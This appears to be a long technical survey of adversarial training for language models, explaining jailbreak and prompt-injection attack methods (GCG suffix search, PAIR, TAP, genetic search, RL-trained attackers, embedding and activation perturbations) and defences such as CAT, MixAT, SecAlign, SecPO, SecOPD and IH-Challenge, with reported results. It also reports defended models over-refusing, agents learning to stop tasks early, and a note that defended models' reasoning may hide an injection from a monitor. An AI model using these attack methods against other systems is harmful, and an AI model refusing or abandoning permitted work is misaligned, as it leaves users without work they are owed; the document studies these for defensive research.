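GCG starts from an arbitrary suffix. For each position, it uses the gradient to estimate how much each replacement token would raise the probability of the target. This estimate is rough because it treats a token as something that can change gradually, so GCG uses it only to shortlist replacements. It then runs the model on several hundred versions of the suffix, each with one token replaced, keeps the best version and repeats the process from there.

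Most of GCG's computation goes into trial runs. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) counted the passes used by R2D2, an earlier method by Mazeika and colleagues that trains a model against GCG suffixes. Each adversarial example took 2,565 forward passes (runs of the model on an input) and 5 backward passes (computations of a gradient). That is 513 forward passes for each backward pass, so a full attack of 500 steps would take about 257,000 passes in total. R2D2 avoids running a full attack for each example by improving its stored suffixes a few steps at a time during training.

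The suffixes look like strings of unrelated tokens, and many work only on the model used to find them. Zou and colleagues transferred some from small open models to large commercial ones. But *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) tested prompts from several attacks on Llama-3-8B against five other models, and found that GCG's transferred far less often than fluent prompts from a text generator. GCG also suits agents badly, because agents alternate between writing text and calling tools, and no gradient passes through a tool call. For this reason, *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of prompt injection, tested its agents only with attacks that need no gradients.

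### Tree and genetic search

An attacker without access to gradients can still revise a prompt using the defender's replies. In PAIR, a method by Chao and colleagues, an attacker model writes a prompt and repeatedly uses each reply to rewrite it. Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) produces several rewrites at each step. A judge scores how close each came to success, and TAP drops the low-scoring ones and branches again from the rest.

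Genetic search keeps a population of prompts and produces new ones from it over many generations. He, Wang and colleagues used a version that sorts candidates into a grid by their characteristics and keeps the best in each cell. A prompt that scores poorly can therefore survive if it is unlike the others, whereas TAP would prune it. This helps when a successful attack can only be reached by way of prompts that score poorly.

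These methods need only black-box access, and the prompts they produce are usually fluent and tailored to one task. The search starts over for each task and can need hundreds of runs of the defender, as well as calls to the attacker and judge models. At 300 runs per task, attacking 5,000 training tasks would take 1.5 million defender runs. He, Wang and colleagues consider both searches strong tests of a finished model but think they require too much computation to generate thousands of training attacks.

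### An attacker trained by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning spreads the compute used for search over many tasks by training an attacker, a language model $\pi_\phi$. Training updates the weights $\phi$ after each batch of attempts, so what the attacker learns on one task helps on the next. Once trained, it can write an attack in a single pass. The method works even when the defender makes tool calls, because the trainer needs only the outcome of each attempt. The attacker can start as a copy of the defender, so the trainer does not need a stronger model.

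A common training algorithm is *group-relative policy optimisation* (GRPO). For each task, the attacker samples a group of $G$ attacks. The trainer runs the defender on each of them and records a reward $r_i$, for example 1 for success and 0 for failure. GRPO then compares each reward with the rest of its group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma},\qquad \mu=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}r_j,\qquad \sigma=\sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}(r_j-\mu)^2}.$$

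The result $A_i$ is the *advantage*. The update raises the probability of attacks with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative advantage, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

Suppose the attacker writes eight attacks on an email assistant and two succeed. The mean reward is $2/8=0.25$, and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25\times0.75}=0.433$. Each success has an advantage of $0.75/0.433=1.73$, and each failure has an advantage of $-0.25/0.433=-0.58$. The total advantage of the two successes is equal in magnitude to that of the six failures. Other outcomes for a group of eight give the following values.

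| Successes out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | no successes | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | no failures |

If all eight attacks fail, every reward equals the mean, so the differences and the standard deviation are all zero. Implementations add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, so each advantage is zero. The same happens if all eight succeed. In both cases, the attacker learns nothing from the group, even though the defender had to be run eight times.

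This becomes a serious problem as the defender improves. If each attack has a 1 per cent chance of success, only 7.7 per cent of groups of eight ($1-0.99^8$) contain any success, and the rest give no training signal. Graded scores, such as those from Wallace and colleagues' rubrics for jailbreaks, help because failed attacks can still differ in how close they came. But dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the differences between scores. If a judge gives six hopeless attacks a score of 0 and two equally hopeless ones 0.01, the advantages are again −0.58 and 1.73, and the attacker learns as strongly from the judge's noise as from two real successes.

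To build a training set, He, Wang and colleagues keep every successful attack from the attacker's whole training run. This yields more data than sampling from the finished attacker, and it preserves early strategies that the attacker later dropped. The attacker drops strategies because GRPO reinforces whatever has worked. This can end in mode collapse, and several teams have added rewards for variety to prevent it. Wallace and colleagues also gave their attacker a tool for querying the defender.

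### Perturbing embeddings instead of text

Every search so far has to produce text, and that is why each needs so many trials. A language model does not compute with tokens directly. It first turns each token into a list of numbers, its *embedding*, and an attacker with the weights can change those numbers slightly, just as image attacks change pixels. Xhonneux and colleagues built a training method on this idea, *continuous adversarial training* (CAT). For a harmful request $x$, the attack repeats the step

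$$\delta\leftarrow\delta+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta\log\pi_\theta(y^{-}\mid x+\delta)\big)$$

ten times. Here $x+\delta$ stands for the request's embeddings with a small shift added to each, $\alpha$ is the step size, and a limit $\epsilon$ keeps the shifts small. The defender then trains to make the harmful reply $y^{-}$ less probable and a fixed refusal $y^{+}$ more probable on the shifted input. It also trains on ordinary conversations, to stop it from refusing everything. A second version, CAPO, drops the ordinary conversations and instead penalises the model for moving too far from its original behaviour.

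Attacking embeddings takes far less computation than GCG because each gradient step can be applied directly. GCG has to test about 500 actual token substitutions after each gradient to find out which one works. An embedding attack skips this search and finishes in ten forward and ten backward passes. Generating one adversarial example this way takes about 128 times less computation than in R2D2, and a whole CAPO training run took 299 times fewer passes.

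However, the shifted embeddings may not match any possible prompt, because the vocabulary has only one embedding per token and a shift normally ends between them. Xhonneux and colleagues limited the shifts to between 5 and 10 per cent of the average size of an embedding, which is probably too little to reach any other token. The attack also leaves the number of tokens unchanged, whereas a real attacker can add a suffix or rewrite the whole request. So the permitted set $\mathcal{S}$ in training leaves out the prompts that users send and consists almost entirely of inputs that no user could send. Low loss on this set doesn't guarantee anything about real prompts, so experiments are needed to test whether the training helps against them.

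Training against embedding attacks does improve robustness to at least some other attacks. Phi-3-mini trained with CAPO withstood every GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN attack in the main tests (AutoDAN is a genetic search over jailbreak prompts). When Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma on the same data without the perturbations, it gained no robustness, so the benefit came from the perturbations and not just from extra training on refusals. They also report a correlation of 0.99 between models' losses under embedding attacks and under GCG. The p-value of 0.0075 implies that this correlation rests on only four data points, so it is weak evidence that one loss can predict the other.

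*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) gives a partial theoretical explanation of why adversarial training on embeddings might also protect against text attacks. It analyses a simplified model that learns a task from examples in its prompt, and derives an upper bound on the model's error under real prompt attacks. This bound falls as the embedding shifts used in training grow larger. Because the model is simplified, the bound cannot predict how much a real chatbot will gain.

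Xhonneux and colleagues also noticed a failure that the perturbations did not fix. Their harmful training requests were mostly short commands. In conversation, both their models and the R2D2 model tended to refuse commands and to accept the same requests worded as polite questions, whether or not the content was harmful. In the clearest case, the R2D2 model refused a command to tell a story and answered a polite question about making a weapon. The attack never reached the polite wording because a slightly perturbed command is still close to a command.

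### Perturbing internal activations

An attacker can also leave the embeddings alone and alter the numbers that the model computes from them at later layers, its *activations*. Two groups, Casper and colleagues and Sheshadri and colleagues, developed this method in 2024 under the name *latent adversarial training* (LAT). The motive, as *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) describes it, is that activations represent high-level concepts more abstractly than the input does, so robustness at this level may last better. Write the model as a first part $f_\theta$, which turns the prompt into activations, and a second part $g_\theta$, which turns activations into a reply. The objective is then

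$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ \Big[L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\,y^{+}\big)-L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\,y^{-}\big)\Big],$$

where $L$ is low when the given reply is probable. The attack pushes the model away from the safe reply and towards the harmful one, and training pushes it back. Casper and colleagues' original attack was untargeted: it made the correct output less probable without aiming at any particular harmful one. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) gives typical settings for the targeted version. The attack perturbs the embeddings and the activations at layers 8, 16 and 24, and takes 16 gradient steps, after which the model's weights receive four updates.

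A perturbation to the activations at layer 16, for example, can create a combination of activations that no input would produce, even if the attacker could choose the embeddings freely. The advantage is that the trainer does not need to know which prompt would cause a failure. If an unknown trigger works by producing a certain pattern of activations, the attack may find the pattern without finding the trigger. Casper and colleagues found that LAT sometimes made a model stop responding to triggers planted in its training data.

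LAT needs less computation than token search, but still a substantial amount. In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) estimate that an eight-step attack takes about two-thirds of the computation. They removed a quarter of the units in the feed-forward layers from a copy of the model, ran the attack on that smaller copy, and applied the resulting perturbation to the full model. Together with a method that trains only 0.0118 per cent as many parameters, this cut the computation per training step by 29.6 per cent on average, with some loss of robustness. They tested only classifiers, which choose a label instead of writing a reply. *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) reports that LAT also needs more than 150,000 training samples and can severely reduce a model's usefulness.

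### Combining text and embedding attacks

Dékány and colleagues designed MixAT to combine the broad coverage of text attacks with the low compute requirements of embedding attacks. A language model first paraphrases the harmful request using one of 40 persuasion strategies, without querying the model being trained. The paraphrases for a whole training run cost less than a dollar. MixAT then shifts the paraphrase's embeddings as CAT does, so the gradient search explores a small neighbourhood around a prompt that is already adversarial. About half the training batches use paraphrases and half use the plain requests.

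The table gives their results for Zephyr-7B, a small open chat model. The attack columns show the percentage of 40 harmful requests on which an attack succeeded, and "any attack" counts a request if at least one of seven methods succeeded on it. The next column shows the percentage of 250 harmless requests, chosen to detect over-refusal, that the model answered.

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Any attack | Harmless requests answered | Estimated training cost (US$) |
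|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 97.5 | 100.0 | 98.8 | – |
| R2D2 (GCG suffixes) | 0.0 | 7.5 | 77.5 | 33.6 | 192 |
| CAT (embeddings) | 5.0 | 42.5 | 70.0 | 50.8 | 20 |
| LAT (activations) | 45.0 | 85.0 | 97.5 | 93.2 | 8 |
| Paraphrases only | 55.0 | 15.0 | 77.5 | 94.0 | 9 |
| MixAT | 12.5 | 0.0 | 15.0 | 74.0 | 11 |
| MixAT with some GCG suffixes | 2.5 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 56.4 | 80 |

After training against a single kind of attack, models were still vulnerable to some other kind on 70 to 97.5 per cent of the requests. R2D2 stopped GCG completely, yet at least one of the seven methods still succeeded on more than three-quarters of the requests. Training on paraphrases stopped most of PAIR's attacks but few of GCG's. MixAT, which adds shifts on top of the paraphrases, reduced the share of requests broken by any attack to 15 per cent (12.5 in the paper's text). Training on both kinds of attack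 in separate batches reduced it to 22.5 per cent. Combining the attacks in one input therefore accounts for some of the improvement, although the difference is three or four requests out of 40.

The LAT row is less informative than it looks because Dékány and colleagues had to train their own Zephyr model with LAT and struggled to find good settings. Another of their attempts lowered the "any attack" figure to 52.5 per cent but ruined the model's performance on a test of school science questions. For Llama-3-8B they used a published LAT model, which had an "any attack" figure of 40 per cent, compared with 25 for MixAT and 82.5 for CAT. However, the MixAT version of Llama-3-8B answered only 40 per cent of the harmless requests, down from 98 per cent before training.

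The PAIR column also reverses an earlier result. Xhonneux and colleagues reported that PAIR succeeded on 10 per cent of requests against the CAT version of Zephyr and 40 per cent against the R2D2 version, whereas Dékány and colleagues found 42.5 and 7.5 per cent respectively. Chance alone is unlikely to explain so large a change, even with only 40 requests. A difference in set-up is a more likely cause, because PAIR's strength depends on which model writes the prompts and how many revisions it is allowed. A single PAIR figure is therefore poor evidence that one training method is better than another.

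MixAT also directly tests whether attacks need to be updated as the defended model changes. In a static version, Dékány and colleagues generated all the attacks against the original model before training began. The share of requests that at least one attack could break rose from 12.5 to 25 per cent on Zephyr and from 25 to 52.5 per cent on Llama-3-8B. The requests and the general method were the same, so searching again as the weights changed roughly halved this share. This fits the min-max objective, which requires a new worst-case input after each update.

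### Successors in 2026

Two methods from 2026 keep the embedding attack but change other parts of the training. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) introduces WARDEN, which changes how much each example counts. CAT averages the loss over its examples, so a few requests with a very high loss can have little effect when there are many easy ones. WARDEN instead gives example $i$ a weight proportional to $\exp(L_i/\tau)$, where $L_i$ is its loss under attack and $\tau$ adjusts during training. For four examples with losses of 1, 1, 1 and 3, an average gives the last a weight of 25 per cent, while WARDEN gives it 71 per cent if $\tau=1$ and 29 per cent if $\tau=10$. Mislabelled examples also tend to have a high loss, so WARDEN relies on clean data.

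On Mistral-7B, adding WARDEN to CAPO reduced the average attack success rate over four attacks (plain requests, human-written jailbreaks, AutoDAN and GCG) from 44.1 to 20.6 per cent. Adding it to CAT reduced the average from 10.0 to 5.6 per cent. On Llama-3-8B, one version of WARDEN combined with CAT reached 0 per cent but answered only 65 per cent of 40 simple harmless questions. These tests did not include PAIR, TAP or persuasive paraphrases, the attacks that most often got past CAT in Dékány and colleagues' tests, so the low averages are little evidence about CAT's main weakness.

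Hu and colleagues instead address the narrowness of the training requests, which also made earlier models refuse commands and answer polite questions. They note that models trained against strong attacks still fail when someone rewrites a request in the past tense or another language. Their method, *distributional adversarial training* (DAT), works backwards from harmful replies to prompts. It uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text at any position, whereas an ordinary language model can only continue a prompt. They give the diffusion model the beginning of a harmful reply and have it fill in a prompt that could have led there. They sampled 1,000 prompts for each of 100 harmful behaviours, tried them on the defender, kept the 16 that worked best for each behaviour, and applied the CAT attack to those prompts.

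They tested the result on 100 harmful behaviours from another benchmark. The table shows the percentage of behaviours on which each attack succeeded against Llama-3-8B.

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Plain request | Diffusion prompts | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 30 | 99 | 33 | 98 | 100 |
| CAT | 4 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 88 | 88 |
| LAT | 9 | 15 | 0 | 1 | 94 | 94 |
| MixAT with GCG suffixes | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 77 | 77 |
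| Diffusion prompts, no embedding attack | 20 | 13 | 88 | 4 | 23 | 88 |
| DAT | 8 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 32 | 36 |

DAT has by far the lowest figure for "any attack", but almost all of its lead comes from the diffusion prompts, which were generated by the same method as its training prompts. On GCG, PAIR and plain requests it does slightly worse than MixAT. The diffusion attack is still a fair test in one respect, because its prompts are ordinary text that a user could send. They broke every model trained without such prompts on at least 77 per cent of behaviours. The table does not establish that DAT resists fluent prompts from a different generator better than MixAT does. PAIR is the only attack of that kind in the table, and MixAT does slightly better on it.

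In the row without the embedding attack, training on diffusion prompts alone protected the model against more diffusion prompts, but Best-of-N's small random changes still succeeded on 88 per cent of behaviours, which is why Hu and colleagues keep both parts. They also tested whether the choice of prompts mattered. With settings that made the models equally willing to answer harmless requests, training on the 16 most effective prompts per behaviour protected the model against the diffusion attack on 78 per cent of behaviours. Training on the 16 least effective protected it on 39 per cent, less than the 46 per cent achieved with a single effective prompt.

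## What the model is trained to do under attack

A successful attack reveals an output the defender should not have produced, but training also needs a target output to replace it. For a language model, that target depends on the kind of attack and on what the user legitimately wanted.

### The correct output

The simplest way to train a model against jailbreaks is to teach it a fixed refusal, as Xhonneux and colleagues did. Refusing works poorly when a request has both innocent and harmful uses. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how OpenAI trained models to give a safe partial answer in such cases. Someone who asks which cleaning products are dangerous together, for example, can get a list of combinations to avoid without a method for producing the gas. The reward falls in proportion to the severity of any unsafe content and rises with how much the output helps the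 user, directly or indirectly. Because the reward depends on what the output contains, the model does not have to guess what the user intends. GPT-5, trained this way, was more helpful than the older o3, and its remaining failures were less severe, though the two models differ in many other ways. Controlled experiments showed the same pattern.

The correct response to an indirect prompt injection is to finish the user's task. Because the trainer planted the injection, the trainer can also remove it and record what the original model does with the clean input. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) defines correct behavior on the attacked input as what the original model does on the clean one. Under this definition, the agent should still follow some instructions in web pages and emails. For example, a booking site may tell the agent to enter a confirmation code from the user's inbox,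 and the agent should do so because that instruction is also in the clean input. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) defines the problem more narrowly. It assumes that the application labels each part of the input as trusted or untrusted, and it excludes tasks in which the agent must follow an instruction from the untrusted part.

### Copying the actions from a clean run

*StruQ* (2024) introduced the *structured query*, in which a program passes the user's prompt and the outside data to the model in separately marked parts. Its training method is supervised fine-tuning, which makes the model more likely to reproduce a given text. For an agent, the trainer runs the original model on the clean input, records its actions $a_1,\dots,a_T$, plants an injection in the data, and minimises

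$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid h'_t),$$

where $h'_t$ is everything in the model's input before step $t$, including the injection. The loss is low if the recorded actions remain probable despite the injection. StruQ starts with a model that cannot yet follow instructions, so from the beginning it learns to follow only those in the prompt part.

*StruQ* reports that the resulting models withstood many kinds of hand-written injection with little loss of utility, and were somewhat more resistant to attacks optimised by a search procedure. The method's weakness is that it trains the model only on recorded actions. If the model does something else, such as abandoning the task at the first suspicious sentence, the recording has no example of how to recover.

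### Preferring one reply to another

Supervised fine-tuning gives the model only a good reply to copy. *SecAlign* (2024) added a bad reply to avoid, and *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) refined the recipe for agents. Meta-SecAlign takes an ordinary instruction with its data, such as a request to summarise an article, and inserts an instruction from another example at the beginning or end of the data. The original model's reply to the clean request becomes the preferred answer $y^{+}$, and its reply to the inserted instruction becomes the rejected answer $y^{-}$. Using the model's own replies avoids teaching it a different style along with the security rule.

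The loss is DPO, as in Wang and colleagues' method against jailbreaks. As there, $g_\pi(x)$ is how far a model leans towards the bad answer, in log-probability. If $\pi_0$ is the original model and $x'$ is the attacked version of the clean input $x$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g_{\pi_0}(x')-g_{\pi_\theta}(x')\,]\big).$$

This training works well against fixed attacks but badly against adaptive ones. In *SecOPD*, Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026) applied the Meta-SecAlign recipe to Qwen3.6-27B, an open model. They then attacked the result with PISmith, which uses reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker model against each defender. With ten tries per test case, the attacker succeeded in 94.0 per cent of cases, compared with 97.9 per cent against the undefended model.

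Chen and colleagues trace part of the problem to the reference term $g_{\pi_0}(x')$. The original model leans heavily towards the bad answer when the input contains an injection, so the defender can get a low loss merely by leaning that way much less. Their loss, SecPO, changes one input. It computes the reference term on the clean text:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SecPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g_{\pi_0}(x)-g_{\pi_\theta}(x')\,]\big).$$

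As an invented example, suppose the original model has $g=20$ on the attacked input and $g=-40$ on the clean one, and the partly trained defender has $g=-20$ on the attacked input. With $\beta=0.1$, the bracketed difference times $\beta$ is $0.1\times(20+20)=4$ under DPO. The size of the next update is proportional to $\sigma(-4)=0.018$, so DPO has almost stopped learning from this example. Under SecPO the same product is $0.1\times(-40+20)=-2$, and the size of the update is proportional to $\sigma(2)=0.88$, about 49 times as large. Both updates point in the same direction. If an injection barely changes the original model's $g$, the two reference terms are nearly equal and so are the updates. SecPO therefore puts more weight on the examples where the injection had the most effect.

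On the same training data, DPO lowered the average log-probability of the bad replies to about −400, and SecPO lowered it to about −700. Chen and colleagues also replaced Meta-SecAlign's fixed injections with attacks from a PAIR search, which tries up to 240 candidates for each training example. Across three adaptive attacks, the searched injections reduced attack success by a factor of 1.5 to 14.5, and SecPO reduced it by a further factor of 2.4 to 4.6. They tested the final model on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents use tools for banking, travel, messaging and office work, and the tool outputs contain injections. An adaptive attacker with 800 attempts per task succeeded on 8.8 per cent of tasks against the final model, compared with 78.8 per cent against Meta-SecAlign.

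### Rewarding the model's own attempts

Reinforcement learning doesn't need a written reply to copy. The model attempts the task under attack, and the trainer scores the outcome. He, Wang and colleagues give the common reward as

$$r=u\,(1-v),$$

where $u$ is 1 if the agent completes the user's task and 0 if it does not, and $v$ is the same for the injected task. For the email assistant, which should summarise two emails and ignore an order to send a message, there are four possible outcomes. The last column gives the reward if the trainer scores only security, $1-v$.

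| Summary written | Message sent | What happened | $u(1-v)$ | $1-v$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Ignored the order and finished | 1 | 1 |
| Yes | Yes | Finished, but also obeyed the order | 0 | 0 |
| No | No | Stopped early | 0 | 1 |
| No | Yes | Obeyed the order and left the summary undone | 0 | 0 |

Rewarding security alone gives an agent the maximum score for stopping as soon as an email looks odd. The product $u(1-v)$ removes that incentive, but it gives an early stop the same reward, 0, as a successful attack. Suppose that two of eight attempts finish safely and the other six obey the attacker. Under the GRPO calculation described earlier, each safe attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each of the others has −0.58. These advantages would be the same if the six had stopped early instead. If no attempt finishes safely, the agent learns nothing from either kind of failure.

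The agent can still learn to give up, because the advantage applies to every token of an attempt. In the six attempts that obeyed the attacker, the agent probably also did legitimate things, such as opening an attachment or using a code from an email. For a step that all eight attempts share, the positive and negative advantages cancel, since $2\times1.73\approx6\times0.58$. But a harmless step that is more common in the failed attempts becomes less probable, and acting on what an email contains is likely to be such a step. If the agent does this less, it stops early more often, and stopping early instead of obeying an injection doesn't lower the reward. Unattacked tasks in the training mix counteract this, because an early stop on those tasks scores 0 and a finished task scores 1.

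He, Wang and colleagues offer this only as a possible explanation for a drop they measured in task completion. Llama-3.1-8B completed 40 per cent of ordinary AgentDojo tasks before training, 30 per cent after reinforcement learning with this reward, and 15 per cent after supervised fine-tuning on the same attacks.

One remedy is to reward safety, progress on the user's task, and correct format separately. *CoDeL* (Yang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) does this, so an agent that does half the work before stopping can score higher than one that does none. Another remedy is to train the agent's reasoning as well. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (Asokan, 2026) uses several rewards at once and has the agent reason after each tool output about whether its next action fits the user's task. Six adaptive attacks without access to the weights succeeded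 an average of 2.92 per cent of the time on one model and 3.75 per cent on another, and the models kept most of their utility.

### IH-Challenge

Models can also use refusal as a shortcut in tasks where they must keep a secret. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) built a training set at OpenAI meant to prevent this. It teaches the *instruction hierarchy*, which gives system messages the highest priority, followed by the application developer's messages, the user's messages and tool outputs. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) links disallowed content, leaks of private information and prompt injection to failures to follow this hierarchy.

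Guo and colleagues define the rule by starting with the set $\mathcal{B}_0$ of all possible replies and going down the ranks. If $\mathcal{C}_i$ is the set of replies that the $i$-th role would accept, then

$$\mathcal{B}_i=\begin{cases}\mathcal{B}_{i-1}\cap\mathcal{C}_i & \text{if this intersection is not empty,}\\ \mathcal{B}_{i-1} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If the system message requires valid JSON and the user wants the text in French, the model can satisfy both. If the user wants plain prose instead, the model can't satisfy both and keeps to JSON.

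Each training task has a high-priority instruction, an empty slot for a conflicting message of lower priority, and a Python program that checks the reply. Guo and colleagues chose tasks that are easy apart from the conflict, so that a failure reflects poor prioritising and not poor arithmetic. They left out jailbreaks, which no program can grade reliably. The tasks fall into four groups:

- A single rule, such as including the word "kiwi" or never revealing a PIN.
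- Between two and six such rules together.
- Extracting a piece of information from a message and returning it in a strict format, such as the last city that the message names.
- Harmless requests that an attacker rewords to look forbidden, for example about a password that the system message describes as not confidential. A refusal counts as a failure.

A language model wrote the tasks, their checking programs, and sample replies that should pass or fail. Guo and colleagues kept the tasks whose programs sorted these samples correctly, then reviewed them by hand. During training, a frozen attacker model without safety guardrails writes a message for the slot, tries it on the current defender, gets the program's result, and revises the message until its budget runs out. The trainer inserts the final message, samples several replies from the defender, and updates it by reinforcement learning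 on the program's scores. Training also includes some ordinary tasks, such as writing and tool use, to preserve the model's other abilities.

They trained GPT-5-Mini this way. Across 16 tests, the average share of conflicts in which the model obeyed the higher-priority instruction rose from 84.1 to 94.1 per cent, but it stayed at 86 per cent for conflicts between system and developer messages. With a safety policy in the system message, unsafe replies fell from 6.6 to 0.7 per cent, although the training tasks contained no jailbreaks. The model's score rose from 44 to 100 per cent on OpenAI's internal collection of prompt injections against agents, but only from 88 to 91 per cent on the public CyberSecEval 2.

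Those injection tests use fixed attacks. Guo and colleagues also hired 127 people to attack the models and revise their attempts. The attackers shared a bounty, usually 510 dollars, for each combination of model and task type. They succeeded on 36.2 per cent of tasks against the original model, with an average of 33 attempts per task, and on 11.7 per cent against the hardened model, with an average of 52. When an attacker model was trained by reinforcement learning against the finished hardened model, its success rate started low but rose throughout training, so the hardened model still had weaknesses that a persistent search could find.

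After training, the model correctly handled 100 per cent of harmless requests on the set's own over-refusal test, up from 79 per cent, but this test closely resembles the training tasks. On a similar test built from TensorTrust, an online game about guarding passwords, its score went from 91 to 90 per cent. This suggests that training did not make the model refuse more, but not that it fixed over-refusal in general. Science and mathematics scores held steady. Graders preferred the model's reply to that of o1, an older OpenAI model, in 71 per cent of ordinary conversations before training and 66 per cent after.

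Guo and colleagues repeated the training without some of the task groups. All figures in the table are percentages, and higher is better in every column, including the one for harmless requests.

| Training tasks | Robustness | Harmless requests handled | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four groups | 94.1 | 95.0 | 95.7 | 77.3 |
| Without the harmless requests | 95.7 | 83.1 | 97.4 | 61.3 |
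| Multiple rules and extraction only | 92.4 | 89.9 | 95.7 | 75.1 |

When trained without the harmless requests, the model is slightly more robust and safer by these measures, but much less helpful. Someone who compared only the robustness and safety scores would choose this version, even though it refuses too much.

### Scoring each token

A reply can answer the user correctly and still obey an injected instruction. Peng and colleagues describe a user who asks for an explanation of biodiversity, with an order to add a sentence about winter injected into the text. The models trained with Meta-SecAlign and with GRPO both explained biodiversity correctly and then added the sentence. Preference training cannot represent such a mixture, which is neither $y^{+}$ nor $y^{-}$, and a single reward penalises the correct explanation along with the extra sentence.

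Their method, SecOPD, uses *on-policy distillation*, in which a model learns from a teacher's scores on text that the model itself wrote. The defender writes a reply $z$ to the attacked input $x'$. A frozen copy of the original model receives the clean input $x$ and the same reply, and each token has the advantage

$$A_t=\log\pi_0(z_t\mid x,z_{<t})-\log\pi_\theta(z_t\mid x',z_{<t}),$$

where $z_{<t}$ is the part of the reply before token $t$. Suppose that the defender begins the winter sentence with a word to which it gives a probability of 0.5, while the frozen copy, which has no injection in its input, gives it 0.0005. The advantage is $\log 0.001=-6.9$, and training makes that word less likely. A word in the explanation to which both give 0.5 has an advantage of zero, so training leaves it alone.

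The table gives their results for Qwen3.6-27B in per cent. SEP is a collection of instructions hidden in ordinary text. The last three rows are for AgentDojo.

| | Original model | Meta-SecAlign | GRPO | SecOPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEP, fixed attacks that succeed | 99.4 | 28.9 | 15.0 | 1.3 |
| SEP, PISmith attacks that succeed | 97.9 | 94.0 | 61.2 | 9.0 |
| AgentDojo, fixed attacks that succeed | 26.7 | 5.5 | 0.7 | 4.7 |
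| User tasks completed, no attack | 92.8 | 92.8 | 82.5 | 90.7 |
| User tasks completed under attack | 74.0 | 90.7 | 79.2 | 79.8 |

SecOPD is far ahead against PISmith, but its AgentDojo results are less favourable. Its 4.7 per cent attack success rate is an average over four kinds of task, and attacks succeeded 24.8 per cent of the time on tasks in the messaging service Slack. Under attack, it also finishes fewer user tasks than Meta-SecAlign.

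The GRPO column is also a weak test of reinforcement learning. The reward covered only security (the $1-v$ of the earlier table), and the unattacked examples served only to keep the model close to its original behaviour. The model could earn this reward by stopping early, so one might expect the drop in completed tasks from 92.8 to 82.5 per cent. We can't infer from this drop how GRPO would have done with a reward for completing the user's task.

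He, Wang and colleagues tested the published SecOPD model with two adaptive searches on 40 pairs of a user task and an injected task. TAP succeeded on 15 per cent of the pairs, compared with 40 per cent for the original model, and genetic search succeeded on 30 per cent, compared with 70 per cent. Ordinary task completion fell from 93.8 to 84.5 per cent in their tests. Peng and colleagues had reported a much smaller loss on the same benchmark, perhaps because they used different settings.

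Peng and colleagues blame the weakness of earlier defences on feedback that covers a whole reply. The SecPO result, which came two months later, in October 2026, from an overlapping group at Berkeley, casts doubt on this explanation. SecPO also gives one score per reply, yet the most successful of three adaptive attacks on the same base model succeeded 13.3 per cent of the time. SecOPD and SecPO both compare the defender with the original model's behaviour on the clean input, while Meta-SecAlign compares it with the original model's behaviour under attack. Using the clean input for this comparison may matter more than scoring each token, although SecPO also trained against stronger attacks.

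As a side effect of this target, the defender learns to write as if the injection were not there. Its reasoning doesn't mention the attack, so a monitor that reads the reasoning for signs of an injection may find none.

### Measuring the cost in usefulness

An agent that does very little can have a low attack success rate. Dhouib and colleagues therefore report this rate alongside benign utility and *utility under attack*, the share of attacked tasks in which the agent still does what the user asked. These three rates do not measure how often an agent completes both the user's task and the attacker's in the same run. In the test of SecOPD with genetic search, the agent finished the user's task in 37 of 40 cases and the attacker's in 12, so it must have done both in at least nine. Averaging the reward $u(1-v)$ over attacked runs would not count these cases as successes.

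To find out where the loss of usefulness comes from, Dhouib and colleagues trained copies of Gemma-4-12B with different losses on the same attacked examples and compared each copy's next-token probabilities with the original model's on 500 ordinary questions. Supervised fine-tuning moved the model 44 times as far as their own method did, and DPO 29 times as far, as measured by KL divergence, which quantifies the difference between two probability distributions. They do not claim that this drift causes the loss of usefulness. They also found a more specific fault in models trained to resist injections. When asked to change a password without further help from the user, the original model used its tools to fetch a verification code and finished the task, but the defended model stopped and asked the user for the code. Training had repeatedly penalised acting on injected text in tool outputs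 and had given much less reward for acting on legitimate text there.

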